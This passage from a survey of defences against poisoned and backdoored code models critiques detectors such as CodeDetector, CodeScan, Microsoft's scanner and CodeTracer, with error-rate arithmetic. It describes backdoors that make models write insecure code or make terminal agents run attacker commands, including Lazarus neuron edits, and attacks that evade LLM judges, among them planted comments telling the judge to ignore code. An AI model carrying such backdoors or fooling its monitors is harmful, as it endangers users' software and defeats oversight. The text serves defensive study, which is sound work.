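An influential token may be legitimate, since the name of a dangerous function is good evidence of a flaw. CodeDetector therefore inserts each influential token into every test sample and measures the model's accuracy again. If accuracy falls by more than a set proportion, CodeDetector treats the token as a trigger and flags all the training samples that contain it. In the worked example from the beginning, the poisoned flaw detector classified 900 of 1,000 functions correctly. With the odd name in every function, it would recognise only 20 of the 500 flawed ones. If it also passed 480 of the 500 safe ones, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, a relative drop of 44%, which is above a threshold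 of 30%.

The table shows the results of Li and colleagues at a 2% poisoning rate. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. Constant unfolding rewrites a number in the code as a calculation that gives the same number.

| Trigger | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | 100% | 89.4% | 0.2% |
| Constant unfolding | 100% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
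| Dead code | 100% | 73.5% | 0.7% |
| Statement written by a language model | 40.8% | 37.7% | 1.4% |

CodeDetector did much worse on the last trigger because the language model wrote a different statement for each program. CodeDetector could find only words that the language model used often.

No independent team has confirmed the high figures. Sun and colleagues reimplemented CodeDetector from the paper, got poor results, and received no reply when they asked its developers for help. They traced at least one failure to triggers made of several common tokens. A complete dead-code statement sharply reduced a clone detector's performance, but no single token from it lowered the F1 score by more than 0.01. The dead code in the 2022 tests included an unusual variable name, which would have given CodeDetector a single token to find. Both sets of results may therefore be accurate for the triggers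 tested.

### Training a detector on altered code

None of these methods is trained on examples of poisoned code. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) presents CodeGarrison, a classifier that is. Three existing models turn each piece of code into lists of numbers, and a neural network learns to tell clean code from altered code. Four tools had altered half of the 250,000 Java samples in the dataset.

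The published breakdown shows 751 false alarms among 20,000 clean samples and 1,665 misses among 20,000 altered ones, for a false positive rate of 3.8% and a recall of 91.7%. Half of the test samples were altered, a far larger share than in a real corpus. If only 1% were altered, about four in five alarms would be false at the same rates.

The altered samples are also adversarial examples, which fool a model that has already been trained, rather than poison in the usual sense. Two of the tools that made them are renaming attacks described earlier in connection with deobfuscation. Ghannoum and Ghafari fine-tuned CodeBERT on the dataset to see how susceptible it was to backdoors, but they report no attack success rate, so it is unclear whether the samples planted a backdoor. CodeGarrison's results show that a classifier can recognise code altered by particular renaming tools, which would help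 against an attacker who used one of them.

Ghannoum and Ghafari also left each tool out of the training data in turn and tested whether CodeGarrison recognised its output. Accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 95.1% for three tools. For CodeFooler, which they had built, it fell to 60.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper also gives this figure as 68.6%, but only 60.9% agrees with the published precision and recall, which imply that CodeGarrison flagged about 55% of the clean samples. Ghannoum and Ghafari say CodeGarrison failed because CodeFooler's changes have little effect on the numbers the classifier uses.

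### Checking the reasoning steps

When the poisoned data includes reasoning, a screener can also check whether that reasoning is correct. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against SABER, the same researchers' attack on models that write a plan before another model writes the code. DeepSeek-R1 checks whether each plan in the training data solves the stated problem and looks for odd formatting that could be a trigger. When it flags a plan, GPT-3.5 writes a new one, using three similar problems with unflagged plans as a guide.

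The table shows the ASR after each defence, with 6% of the data poisoned. The counts are based on assumed totals of 21 and 22 test cases, which fit all the published percentages.

| Defence | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% (17 of 21) | 73% (16 of 22) |
| ONION | 62% (13) | 64% (14) |
| Rewording the user's request | 38% (8) | 45% (10) |
| BKI, which removes samples with suspiciously important words | 38% (8) | 41% (9) |
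| GUARD | 19% (4) | 36% (8) |

GUARD did best on both sets, but it beat BKI by only one case on the second. At a 4% poisoning rate, rewording the request did as well as GUARD on the first set. The published results cover only one attack, and its trigger is unusual formatting, which the judge has instructions to look for.

Checking correctness is still valuable because a judge can find a wrong plan without knowing the trigger. It works less well for insecure code, which usually does what the programmer asked. A judge would have to examine the code's security instead, as static analysers do.

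### Static analysis of the corpus

Static analysers can screen a corpus for the target instead of the trigger, without training a model. They can catch insecure code that an attacker plants openly, but they usually skip comments, which is where COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide it.

CodeBreaker rewrites insecure code so that analysers miss it, although an analyser that had not guided the rewriting still caught some of it. Running several analysers may therefore help, since an attacker cannot test against private rules. But analysers cannot detect poisoning in a flaw-detection dataset where the code is ordinary and only the label is false.

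### Poison without a trigger

Improta's study, from August 2025, is the most direct test of screening for triggerless poison. It used Cotroneo and colleagues' attack, which swaps safe snippets for insecure equivalents, and raised the poisoned share of 1,200 Python training samples from 0% to 20%. Improta applied spectral signatures and activation clustering to three small models and ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on the data itself.

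The table gives precision and recall in percent, with the F1 score in brackets. The last row shows what a defender would score by flagging every sample.

| Method | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 5 / 10 (0.07) | 3 / 2 (0.02) |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 7 / 8 (0.07) | 25 / 12 (0.17) |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 14 / 28 (0.19) | 50 / 25 (0.34) |
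| Semgrep | 30 / 58 (0.40) | 80 / 62 (0.70) |
| Flagging everything | 5 / 100 (0.10) | 20 / 100 (0.33) |

None of the methods was reliable. At a 20% poisoning rate, the best result for spectral signatures barely beat flagging the whole dataset, and activation clustering peaked at an F1 of 0.40. At 5%, spectral signatures on CodeBERT did exactly as well as picking a tenth of the samples at random. Semgrep was clearly better, but it missed about four in ten poisoned samples at every rate. Its precision rose with the poisoning rate, mainly because there were more poisoned samples to find.

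The detectors failed because the poisoned samples had no unusual feature in common. When an attack uses a trigger, every poisoned sample contains it, and the model learns to respond to it, which moves the samples' representations in a common direction. In this attack, one description might concern a database query and another a password, and each insecure snippet resembled its own safe version more than it resembled the other poisoned snippets. The poisoned and clean samples had nearly the same average representation, so Δ in the separability condition was close to zero. Improta did not test KillBadCode or CodeDetector, but both work by finding trigger tokens, which this attack does not use.

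The one thing the poisoned samples had in common was that they were insecure, which explains why Semgrep did best. It also suggests that a triggerless attack with a single target would be easier to find than this one, which covered many types of flaw. For example, the 800 files that Schuster and colleagues planted all chose the same weak encryption mode, and a search for that mode would find them. However, a defender would have to think of searching for it, and would also find code by programmers who had chosen it by mistake.

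Semgrep's false alarms were concentrated in the safe snippets that the attacker replaced. On the clean dataset, it flagged 91 of 1,200 samples. After the attacker replaced 240 safe snippets with insecure ones, it flagged 38 of the remaining 960 clean samples. About 53 of the original false alarms therefore came from those 240 snippets, a rate of 22%, compared with 4% for the rest. A filter that deletes everything Semgrep flags would remove many correct examples of security-sensitive code, which help counteract the poison during training.

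The study's models had at most a few hundred million weights, and its dataset was tiny. Improta measured the general quality of the models' code but not how often they wrote the planted flaws. If a model had barely learned the poison, its representations would contain little trace of it, and a more successful attack might be easier to detect. But the argument about the missing common feature doesn't depend on model size, so a larger model is unlikely to make these methods work.

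### When poisoned files are rare

Most of these tests used datasets in which between 1% and 20% of the samples were poisoned. In a large corpus, the share could be far smaller. If 200 of 1,000,000 files were poisoned, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which is better than most results in this section, would flag 180 poisoned files and 49,990 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
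|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean files | 49,990 | 949,810 | 999,800 |

The detector flags 50,170 files, and only 0.36% of them are poisoned. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 836 hours and might well fail to recognise the poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports that people in the AFRAIDOOR experiments could pick out only 4.45% of the poisoned samples. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.018% for half the flagged files to be poisoned.

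Published precision figures can hide this problem. For one trigger in flaw detection, Sun and colleagues report that KillBadCode has a precision of 96.4%, a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. These figures are consistent only if about half the samples are poisoned. At the experiment's 1% poisoning rate, the detector would flag about 219 poisoned functions and 824 clean ones, for a precision of 21%. The tuning study uses "false positive rate" differently, to mean the share of flagged samples that are clean.

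A developer could delete every flagged file without reviewing it. Losing 5% of a large corpus may do little harm if the false alarms are spread evenly, though Improta's results suggest that an analyser's alarms are not. Deletion would leave 20 of the 200 poisoned files. If an attack needs a fixed number of samples, the attacker would have to plant ten times as many to overcome a detector with 90% recall. That is a real obstacle if each file must also get past a collector's other filters, but a much smaller one if the attacker can generate thousands of varied files automatically.

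A second detector could check the flagged files. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 162 of the 180 poisoned files and about 2,500 of the 49,990 clean ones. Precision would rise from 0.36% to about 6%, but 18 more poisoned files would be missed. Two detectors that both react to unusual names would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining a token-based method with a static analyser makes more sense than using two token-based ones.

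## Tests of checking a finished model and its inputs

People who download a model usually get its weights but not its training data, so they cannot screen that data. Customers of a hosted model can only send requests and read the answers. Both groups can still test the model by searching for a hidden trigger or for the attacker's target, and anyone with the weights can inspect the weights for signs of tampering. A user can also check each input before trusting the model's answer to it.

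### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from an output and works backwards. The tester takes some clean inputs, picks one possible output and searches for a fragment that makes the model give that output whichever input it is added to. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, write the quantity to minimise as

*L*(*t*, *y*) = average over clean inputs *x* of loss(*f*(*x* ⊕ *t*), *y*),

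where *t* is the fragment, *y* is the chosen output and ⊕ means adding the fragment to the input. The loss is small when the model gives *y* a high probability. The tester repeats the search for every possible output and suspects a backdoor if one of them reaches a far lower loss than the rest.

The poisoned flaw detector from the worked example at the beginning labels flawed functions "safe" when they contain an odd name. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 96% on each function with that name, the loss is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04. If the best fragment for the answer "flawed" reaches only 60%, its loss is about 0.51. This large gap suggests that "safe" is the target and the odd name is the trigger. EliBadCode, which Chen and colleagues call the state of the art for code models, works this way and needs direct access to the model.

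A flaw detector has only two outputs, so a tester can try each one as the target. A model that writes code can produce almost anything, so the tester has to search for the trigger and the target together. According to Yan and colleagues, this joint search makes the loss swing up and down instead of settling. They tried three such methods on 20 poisoned code generators, and none recovered a target from any of the models, even with access to their weights.

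Trigger inversion cannot find triggerless poison, because the model outputs the target on ordinary inputs and there is no trigger fragment to recover. The search would still return the best fragment it found, which could mislead the tester.

### Searching for the target

BAIT, a 2025 scanner for general language models, looks for the target instead. A model trained on many copies of the same target tends to complete it once given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way. It scores each continuation by the average probability of its tokens across the prompts, and a high score suggests a planted target. The method needs no trigger, so in principle it also works on triggerless poison.

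On code, this test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Programmers write many things in a standard way, so a harmless token can also lead to the same continuation everywhere. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the word "month" leads a clean model to list the names of the months after every prompt. A planted target may also vary from file to file, because the model adapts the filenames and variable names to each program. This variation lowers the score even when the insecure part is always the same.

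Yan and colleagues measured the second problem by giving BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned models. A real tester would not know this token, but even with it, BAIT recovered the right target from only 36 of the models.

### How CodeScan works

CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues present at the CCS security conference in November 2026, keeps BAIT's idea but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens. It needs only the model's outputs and works as follows:

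1. The tester chooses a type of flaw and collects 20 clean prompts. Each is a real file cut off just before the security-relevant line, at a point where a clean model writes safe code.
2. CodeScan appends one token to all 20 prompts, and the model continues each for up to 60 tokens.
3. CodeScan converts each line of the results into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a statement fit together. It replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so that two lines differing only in a filename look the same.
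4. It groups the results by structure, line by line, and looks for a structure that keeps recurring.
5. From each recurring structure it rebuilds one piece of code, using the most common choice for each part.
6. A language model, GPT-5-mini in most of the tests, judges whether this code contains the chosen flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

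In the fourth step, CodeScan follows the largest group if it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. With groups of 12, 5 and 3, it would follow the 12. If no group is that dominant, it calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of results in group *i*. Entropy is highest, at log₂ *K*, when all *K* groups are the same size. CodeScan stops following the results if *H* exceeds 85% of that maximum, and otherwise follows the two largest groups. Groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3 have an entropy of 1.93 out of a possible 2, so it would stop.

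The fifth step matters because one argument can decide whether a call is safe. For instance, a request to a website may include an argument that turns off certificate checking. The placeholders hide such arguments, so CodeScan has to restore them before the code is judged.

### What CodeScan found in 117 models

The team fine-tuned 111 models from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families, each with about seven billion weights. Of these, 27 were clean and 84 were poisoned. The poisoning attacks were plain insertion, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, with and without a trigger. The targets were cross-site scripting (CWE-79), disabled certificate checks (CWE-295) and a service that accepts connections from every network (CWE-200). Six larger poisoned models, with 14 to 34 billion weights, brought the total to 117, and CodeScan found the target in all six.

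The table shows the results for the 111 smaller models, with a limit of six hours per scan. The counts were calculated from the published rates. "Judge alone" means GPT-5-mini read all 20 results for every token, without the syntax-tree comparison. The times are averages over the poisoned models.

| Method | Right target found, of 84 | Clean models flagged, of 27 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
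| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with the judge | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| Judge alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1 hour |

BAIT flagged 65 of the 84 poisoned models (77%), usually because of the wrong code, but it also flagged 19 of the 27 clean ones (70%). A flag therefore gave almost no information about whether a model was poisoned. BAIT's F1 scores for the three flaws were 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22.

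CodeScan's average F1 was about 0.98. The published numbers are consistent with calculating F1 on the poisoned models alone and counting an alarm about the wrong code as a false positive. CodeScan raised an alarm for all 84 poisoned models but recovered the wrong code from three. Two of these were TrojanPuzzle models, which copy part of the target code from the user's file, and the clean prompts did not contain the word to be copied. The usual method, which counts alarms across both poisoned and clean models, gives a similar F1 of about 0.99. The false positive rate is less certain, because two alarms in 27 clean models are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

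Most of CodeScan's detection ability came from the judge, which found 77 targets on its own. Comparing syntax trees mainly saved time and money. In a sample of models with disabled certificate checks, CodeScan spent about two cents per model on the judge, compared with $2.68 when the judge was used alone. The test slightly favored the rival methods, because the team also let them try the true first token when their time ran out.

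### What the tester must already know

CodeScan looks only for the type of flaw that the tester names in advance. A clean result for cross-site scripting gives no information about weak encryption, and CWE lists hundreds of other types, each of which needs its own prompts and scan. When Yan and colleagues planted all three flaws in one model, CodeScan found them in three minutes, 3.7 hours and 5.4 hours. The last was close to the six-hour limit, after which CodeScan reports a model as clean even if it has not tried every token. In tests on two further flaws, path traversal and unsafe loading of data, CodeScan found the target in all six models.

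The prompts in the main test also suited the attacks unusually well, because they came from files collected for the original evaluation of the CodeBreaker attack. A tester who does not know where the attacker wants the flaw to appear may choose prompts that are less likely to produce it.

Some clean models write insecure code so consistently that a scanner can wrongly flag it as poisoning. In the tests for CWE-200, even clean models often opened a service to every network, a common pattern in tutorials. Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore the usual form of that code. This was safe because they knew the planted target had a different form. Without that knowledge, a real tester would have to choose between accepting many false alarms and making an exception that might hide an attack.

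### Attackers who know about CodeScan

An attacker could plant fewer samples to try to evade detection while keeping the backdoor effective. Yan and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama with cross-site scripting, at poisoning rates from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan recovered the target even when the attack success rate (ASR) was low, and no poisoning rate tested gave a high ASR without exposing the target. This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from one model family, one vulnerability and the simplest attack.

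The team also poisoned one model with three differently structured targets for the same flaw. CodeScan found two and missed the third, but finding any one of them is enough to reject the model. Splitting the poison among three targets had also weakened the attack. With the trigger present, the model suggested the missed target first for only one of 20 prompts.

The judge is the weaker point. CodeBreaker's disguises were meant to evade detection by GPT-4, and newer models detect most of them. When the prompt named the flaw to look for, GPT-4 recognised it in 23% of the most heavily disguised samples, GPT-5-mini in 98% and GPT-5.4 in all of them. Every sample in that test was insecure, so the test does not measure false alarms. But when the team used GPT-5 to create the disguise instead, GPT-5-mini reported the wrong flaw and GPT-5.6 Sol reported none.

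Yan and colleagues count their scan of a model poisoned with this new disguise as a success because the target was visible in the output. But they had supplied the first token and inspected the output by hand, since their judge model could not recognise the flaw. An automatic scan using that judge would probably have missed it, because CodeScan's verdict depends on the judge recognising flaws in the code that the scan reveals.

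### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It needs no extra training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it relies on three signals:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned samples, so it may reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
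- The trigger produces an unusual attention pattern. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens as it processes each one, and here the model focuses on the trigger in isolation. Its output also becomes much less random.
- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger can set off the backdoor too.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, and scores them on these signals to produce a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft claims a low false positive rate, but says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on triggers that always produce the same output, and cannot detect every kind of backdoor.

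Other researchers have tested two of the signals separately. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the signal about approximate triggers, because words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers in its backdoored models. A tester therefore does not have to recover the trigger exactly.

The evidence on memorisation is less encouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a backdoored model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, which can take many forms, and a model may well memorise a fixed phrase better. The test also covered only the scanner's sampling step, so it does not measure the whole scanner's detection rate.

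For code models, the scanner's most important limit is probably its difficulty with outputs that vary. It should work best on targets like the fixed shell command that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining. An insecure line that changes to fit each program should be harder to detect, and with triggerless poison the scanner has no trigger to rank.

### Backdoors edited into the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor without any poisoned training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that directly edits a few neurons in a finished model. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running calculation, scaled by how strongly the input activates it. Some neurons, called dormant, barely respond to ordinary inputs, and changing them hardly affects the model's normal work. Lazarus alters dormant neurons near the end of the network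 so that, when a trigger activates them, each pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command.

An attacker only needs an agent to issue a short command if that command downloads and runs a longer script. Researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work in a terminal. When they used 23 example sessions to fit the edit, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98.8%. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the ASR was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The command never appeared in the sessions without the trigger. These rates measure what the models predicted in recorded sessions, and agents acting freely could behave differently.

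Ordinary tests would probably miss the edit. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for terminal agents, the original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions each completed 37, a difference a user could easily attribute to chance. Microsoft has seen no attackers using the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

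Screening the training data cannot catch Lazarus, since the data may be clean. Comparing the model's weights with the original's can reveal the edit. If someone passes off an edited model as an exact copy, the weights differ only at the edited neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the comparison harder because it changes weights throughout the model, but most of those changes are small, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison but give no detection rates for it.

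They did measure what a tester can find without the original. Their collection contained 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. In one test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had up to two hours to examine a model. In another, a simple classifier used five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, some of which came from studying how the language models had found the edits. One of these adds up the logarithms of the lengths of a neuron's three sets of weights,

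*s* = log ‖*w*_gate‖ + log ‖*w*_up‖ + log ‖*w*_down‖,

and checks whether any neuron's total is unusually high or low for its layer. The first two sets determine when a neuron responds, and the third determines what it adds. The classifier learned from 151 of the models, and the table shows its results on the other 66.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Unedited models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1%) |
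| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (2%) |
| Classifier with five measurements | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |

The classifier caught the most edits, but its false alarms would be a problem for a site that hosts thousands of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had such an edit, the classifier would flag about nine of them along with 967 unedited ones. At its measured rates, Astra would catch about seven and wrongly flag 97. However, Astra never declared a model clean, and it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 unedited models. Opus did declare some models clean, but 47 of those had been edited.

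All 114 edited models were versions of the same three originals, so the classifier was trained on models closely related to those it was tested on. The results do not show how well it would recognise a different kind of edit. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam points out that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who deliberately tries to evade it.

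Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection needs the original weights. But comparing a model with those weights can't reveal a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the developer's original release already contains it. A match only confirms that nobody added another. A digital signature has the same limit, because it shows who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was safe when released.

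### Backdoors that nobody planted

A scanner can also find a trigger in a model that no one has attacked. Chen and colleagues call this a natural backdoor, a shortcut that a model learns from clean data. Suppose nearly all the functions in a dataset with "helper" in their names happen to be safe. A flaw detector might learn to treat the word as evidence of safety, and adding it to a flawed function's name could then make the detector label the function safe.

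Chen and colleagues applied trigger inversion to normally trained models in 44 combinations of model, task and output. The models ranged from CodeBERT to StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, and the tasks were flaw detection, code search, summarising and repair. Natural backdoors were widespread, including in the large models. They were weaker than planted backdoors but still strong enough to be a concern. Inputs with a natural trigger were also hard to tell apart from clean inputs in the model's internal representation, which leaves little difference for methods such as spectral signatures to detect.

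Bias in the training data was one cause of natural triggers, and changing the training procedure made little difference. The triggers also carried over between models that shared a dataset or a design, and from a model to a smaller one trained on its outputs. So an attacker could look for a trigger in a similar model and try it on a product whose weights are secret.

Inputs with a natural trigger fit the earlier definition of an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues argue that natural triggers differ because they reflect patterns the model has learned from real code, whereas an adversarial change can be arbitrary. But the kind of search Chen and colleagues use to find natural triggers would also find arbitrary changes, so it is hard to tell which of the two a single result is.

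Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone poisoned the model. The trigger's strength gives some indication, as does testing it on an independently trained model. If it works there too, it is more likely to be a natural shortcut, unless both models learned from the same poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues also built ScanNBT, a detector for natural backdoors. The triggers it found worked about as well as those from EliBadCode but were much more varied. This variety helps a developer who wants to fix as many weaknesses as possible, but it does not help identify an attacker.

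### Checking one input at a time

A user who suspects a backdoor can look for triggers in each input without changing the model. OSeqL does this by occlusion. It removes parts of the code, runs the model on each shortened version and looks for a prediction that stands out from the rest. If the prediction changes only when one particular line is removed, that line may be the trigger.

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, extend the idea to single names. Their method masks every identifier and every statement in turn and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer *y*:

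*I*ᵢ = | *p*(*y* | full code) − *p*(*y* | code with element *i* masked) |.

In their example, masking a planted statement changed the confidence by 0.68, while masking any other statement hardly changed it. In clean code, several statements usually matter, so the changes are spread more evenly. CodePurify measures the spread by turning the changes into shares and calculating their entropy:

*P*ᵢ = *e*^(*I*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(*I*ⱼ), *H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ.

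Low entropy means one element dominates. CodePurify then treats that element as the trigger, uses CodeBERT to generate a replacement, and gives the repaired code to the model. Deleting a name would break the program, so replacing it does less damage.

The experiments cannot have used the formula exactly as published. For six statements with one change of 0.68 and five of zero, it gives an entropy of 1.75 in natural logarithms, barely below the 1.79 for six equal changes. The suggested default threshold is 0.1, but the formula never gives less than about 0.58 for two or more elements. The researchers probably scaled the changes first. Anyone rebuilding the method would have to work out how, or set the threshold from clean samples, as Mu and colleagues did in their tests.

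They tested it in 2024 on CodeBERT and CodeT5 against four attacks: two with different kinds of dead-code trigger from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, and two from Li and colleagues, one with a dead-code trigger and one with a renaming trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent over these attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. OSeqL does not work on code repair.

| Task and model | No defence | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
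|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw detection, CodeBERT | 99.9 | 74.5 | 63.8 | 44.2 |
| Flaw detection, CodeT5 | 99.1 | 64.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100.0 | 96.7 | 57.3 | 18.0 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 57.3 | 16.9 |
| Code repair, CodeBERT | 99.5 | 47.6 | – | 2.4 |
| Code repair, CodeT5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | – | 2.6 |

OSeqL's average results obscure a large difference between types of attack. In clone detection, it cut the success rate of one dead-code attack on CodeBERT to 9.7%, but an attack that renames identifiers still succeeded at least 97% of the time. OSeqL looks for suspicious lines, and a renamed variable usually appears in several. CodePurify masks every mention of a name at once, and it reduced the same renaming attack's success rate to about 20%.

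Much of the 44.2% for flaw detection with CodeBERT may be ordinary error. Mu and colleagues give no rate for an unpoisoned detector, but such detectors missed more than half of the flawed functions in the experiments on choosing which samples to poison. The 4.3% for CodeT5 is puzzlingly low. That model classified only about 60% of clean functions correctly, so it should miss more flawed functions than that even with the trigger removed, unless it called most functions flawed. The results for clone detection and code repair are better evidence.

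CodePurify only slightly reduced performance on clean inputs, lowering accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points and BLEU scores for repairs by about 0.15 points. By contrast, OSeqL lowered CodeT5's accuracy on flaw detection from 60.5% to 52.3%, and ONION lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score for repairs from 83.3 to 47.8.

CodePurify's accuracy requires extra computing time. A function with 20 distinct names and 15 statements needs 35 extra runs of the model, which is practical for a small flaw detector but takes a lot of computation for a large model that reads whole projects. The user also needs the model's confidence values, which some hosted services do not provide. Mu and colleagues did not test attacks such as AFRAIDOOR, which changes all the local names in a function. Masking one name at a time would leave the others in place, and those might keep the backdoor active.

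## Tests of tracing the poison and undoing its effect

An insecure suggestion from a code model may be the attacker's target, which is a clue that the screening methods lacked. A developer who finds such a suggestion and still has the training data can use it to look for the files responsible. Finding them does not repair the model, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

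### From a bad completion to the training files

*Beware What You Autocomplete* presents CodeTracer, a tracing method from July 2026. It needs the fine-tuning data, the programmer's prompt and the model's bad completion, but no records of the training run itself. It has three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, summarises the unsafe behaviour and leaves out surface details such as variable names. The summary, or fingerprint, gives the type of flaw, a general template for it and other ways of writing the same thing.
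2. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions and uses a small model to turn each function into a list of numbers. It does the same with the insecure snippet and keeps the 500 files that come closest.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In the second stage, a file's score depends only on its closest function:

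score(*d*) = max over *i* of sim(*f*(*c*), *f*(*d*ᵢ)),

where *c* is the insecure snippet, *d*ᵢ is the *i*-th function in file *d*, *f* turns code into numbers and sim measures how similar two results are. If the method averaged over the whole file, a short piece of poison in a long file would hardly affect the score.

In the main tests, the team searched 80,000 Python files from its collection of more than one million, plus 20 poisoned files per attack (140 for TrojanPuzzle). The poisoned models were CodeGen models fine-tuned on the same files. The eight attacks included COVERT, three versions of CodeBreaker and the plain insertion attack that Schuster and colleagues introduced. The three targets, later used to test CodeScan, were unprotected web templates, disabled certificate checks and services open to every network.

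In these main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Before tracing, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 17% to 89%, depending on the attack and the flaw. With the traced files removed, it was never above 3%. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In a larger test with eight million clean examples and the same amount of poison, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files.

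Much of CodeTracer's success comes from knowing what to look for. On the web-template flaw, a language model that screened the data without a reported completion missed between 62% and 89% of the poisoned files. CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% without the fingerprint. Ten rival tracing methods did far worse than the full version, but most were developed for other problems, such as finding which retrieved document misled a chatbot.

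### What the false positive rate leaves out

The paper rounds CodeTracer's false positive rate to 0.00. The method wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean files per test, or 0.03% to 0.09% of the 80,000. For the attacks with 20 poisoned files, it flagged an average of 44 clean ones, so about two in three flagged files were clean.

The false positive rate could hardly have been high, because the language model judges only 500 files. If it had answered "yes" every time, it would have flagged about 480 clean files, or 0.6% of all clean files. It flagged about 9% of the clean files it judged. The published totals also contain some errors. For TrojanPuzzle and open network services, the accuracy figure implies 168 mistakes, but the two error rates imply about 31.

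Some of the false alarms are probably real flaws in clean files. The judge decides whether a file has the same unsafe behaviour as the completion, and honest programmers also turn off certificate checks or open a service to every network. This explanation fits the web-template flaw less well. Aghakhani and colleagues found that their version of that target was very rare in public code, yet CodeTracer flagged 26 to 52 clean files for it, about as many as for the other two flaws. The judge may also flag code that only resembles the unsafe completion. The CodeTracer paper does not describe the contents of the clean files.

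The harm from flagging 44 extra files depends on what the developer does next. Deleting them from a set of 80,000 removes very little training data, and if they contain the same flaw, the model may be better off without them. Blaming the people who wrote them would be a serious mistake. The paper opens with the question of who planted the bug, but CodeTracer finds code that resembles the bug, so a person would still have to check who posted each file and when.

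A further experiment was meant to show that CodeTracer can distinguish the poisoned files that caused a bad completion from other poisoned files. The training data contained four attacks, only one of which had caused the completion, and the reported false positive rate was again 0.00. Each attack used 20 files, so wrongly flagging all 60 files from the other three would add only 0.075% to that rate. That also rounds to 0.00, so the result does not show whether CodeTracer made the distinction.

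The team also tested two attackers who knew how CodeTracer works, both on the web-template flaw. One added unrelated code to the poisoned functions so that the search would overlook them, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the files. The other added comments telling the judge to ignore the code, and CodeTracer missed 2%. The paper credits the low miss rate against the first attacker to comparing functions separately, but that gives no protection when the extra code is inside the poisoned function, as it was here. CodeTracer may have found most of the padded functions because they were still closer to the snippet than most clean code.

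CodeTracer also assumes that reports are honest. An attacker could submit a false one to get a competitor's code removed from the training set, so the paper recommends that a person review reports first. The method cannot start until someone notices a bad completion, and people may use a poisoned model for a long time before then.

### Sleeper Agents and later safety training

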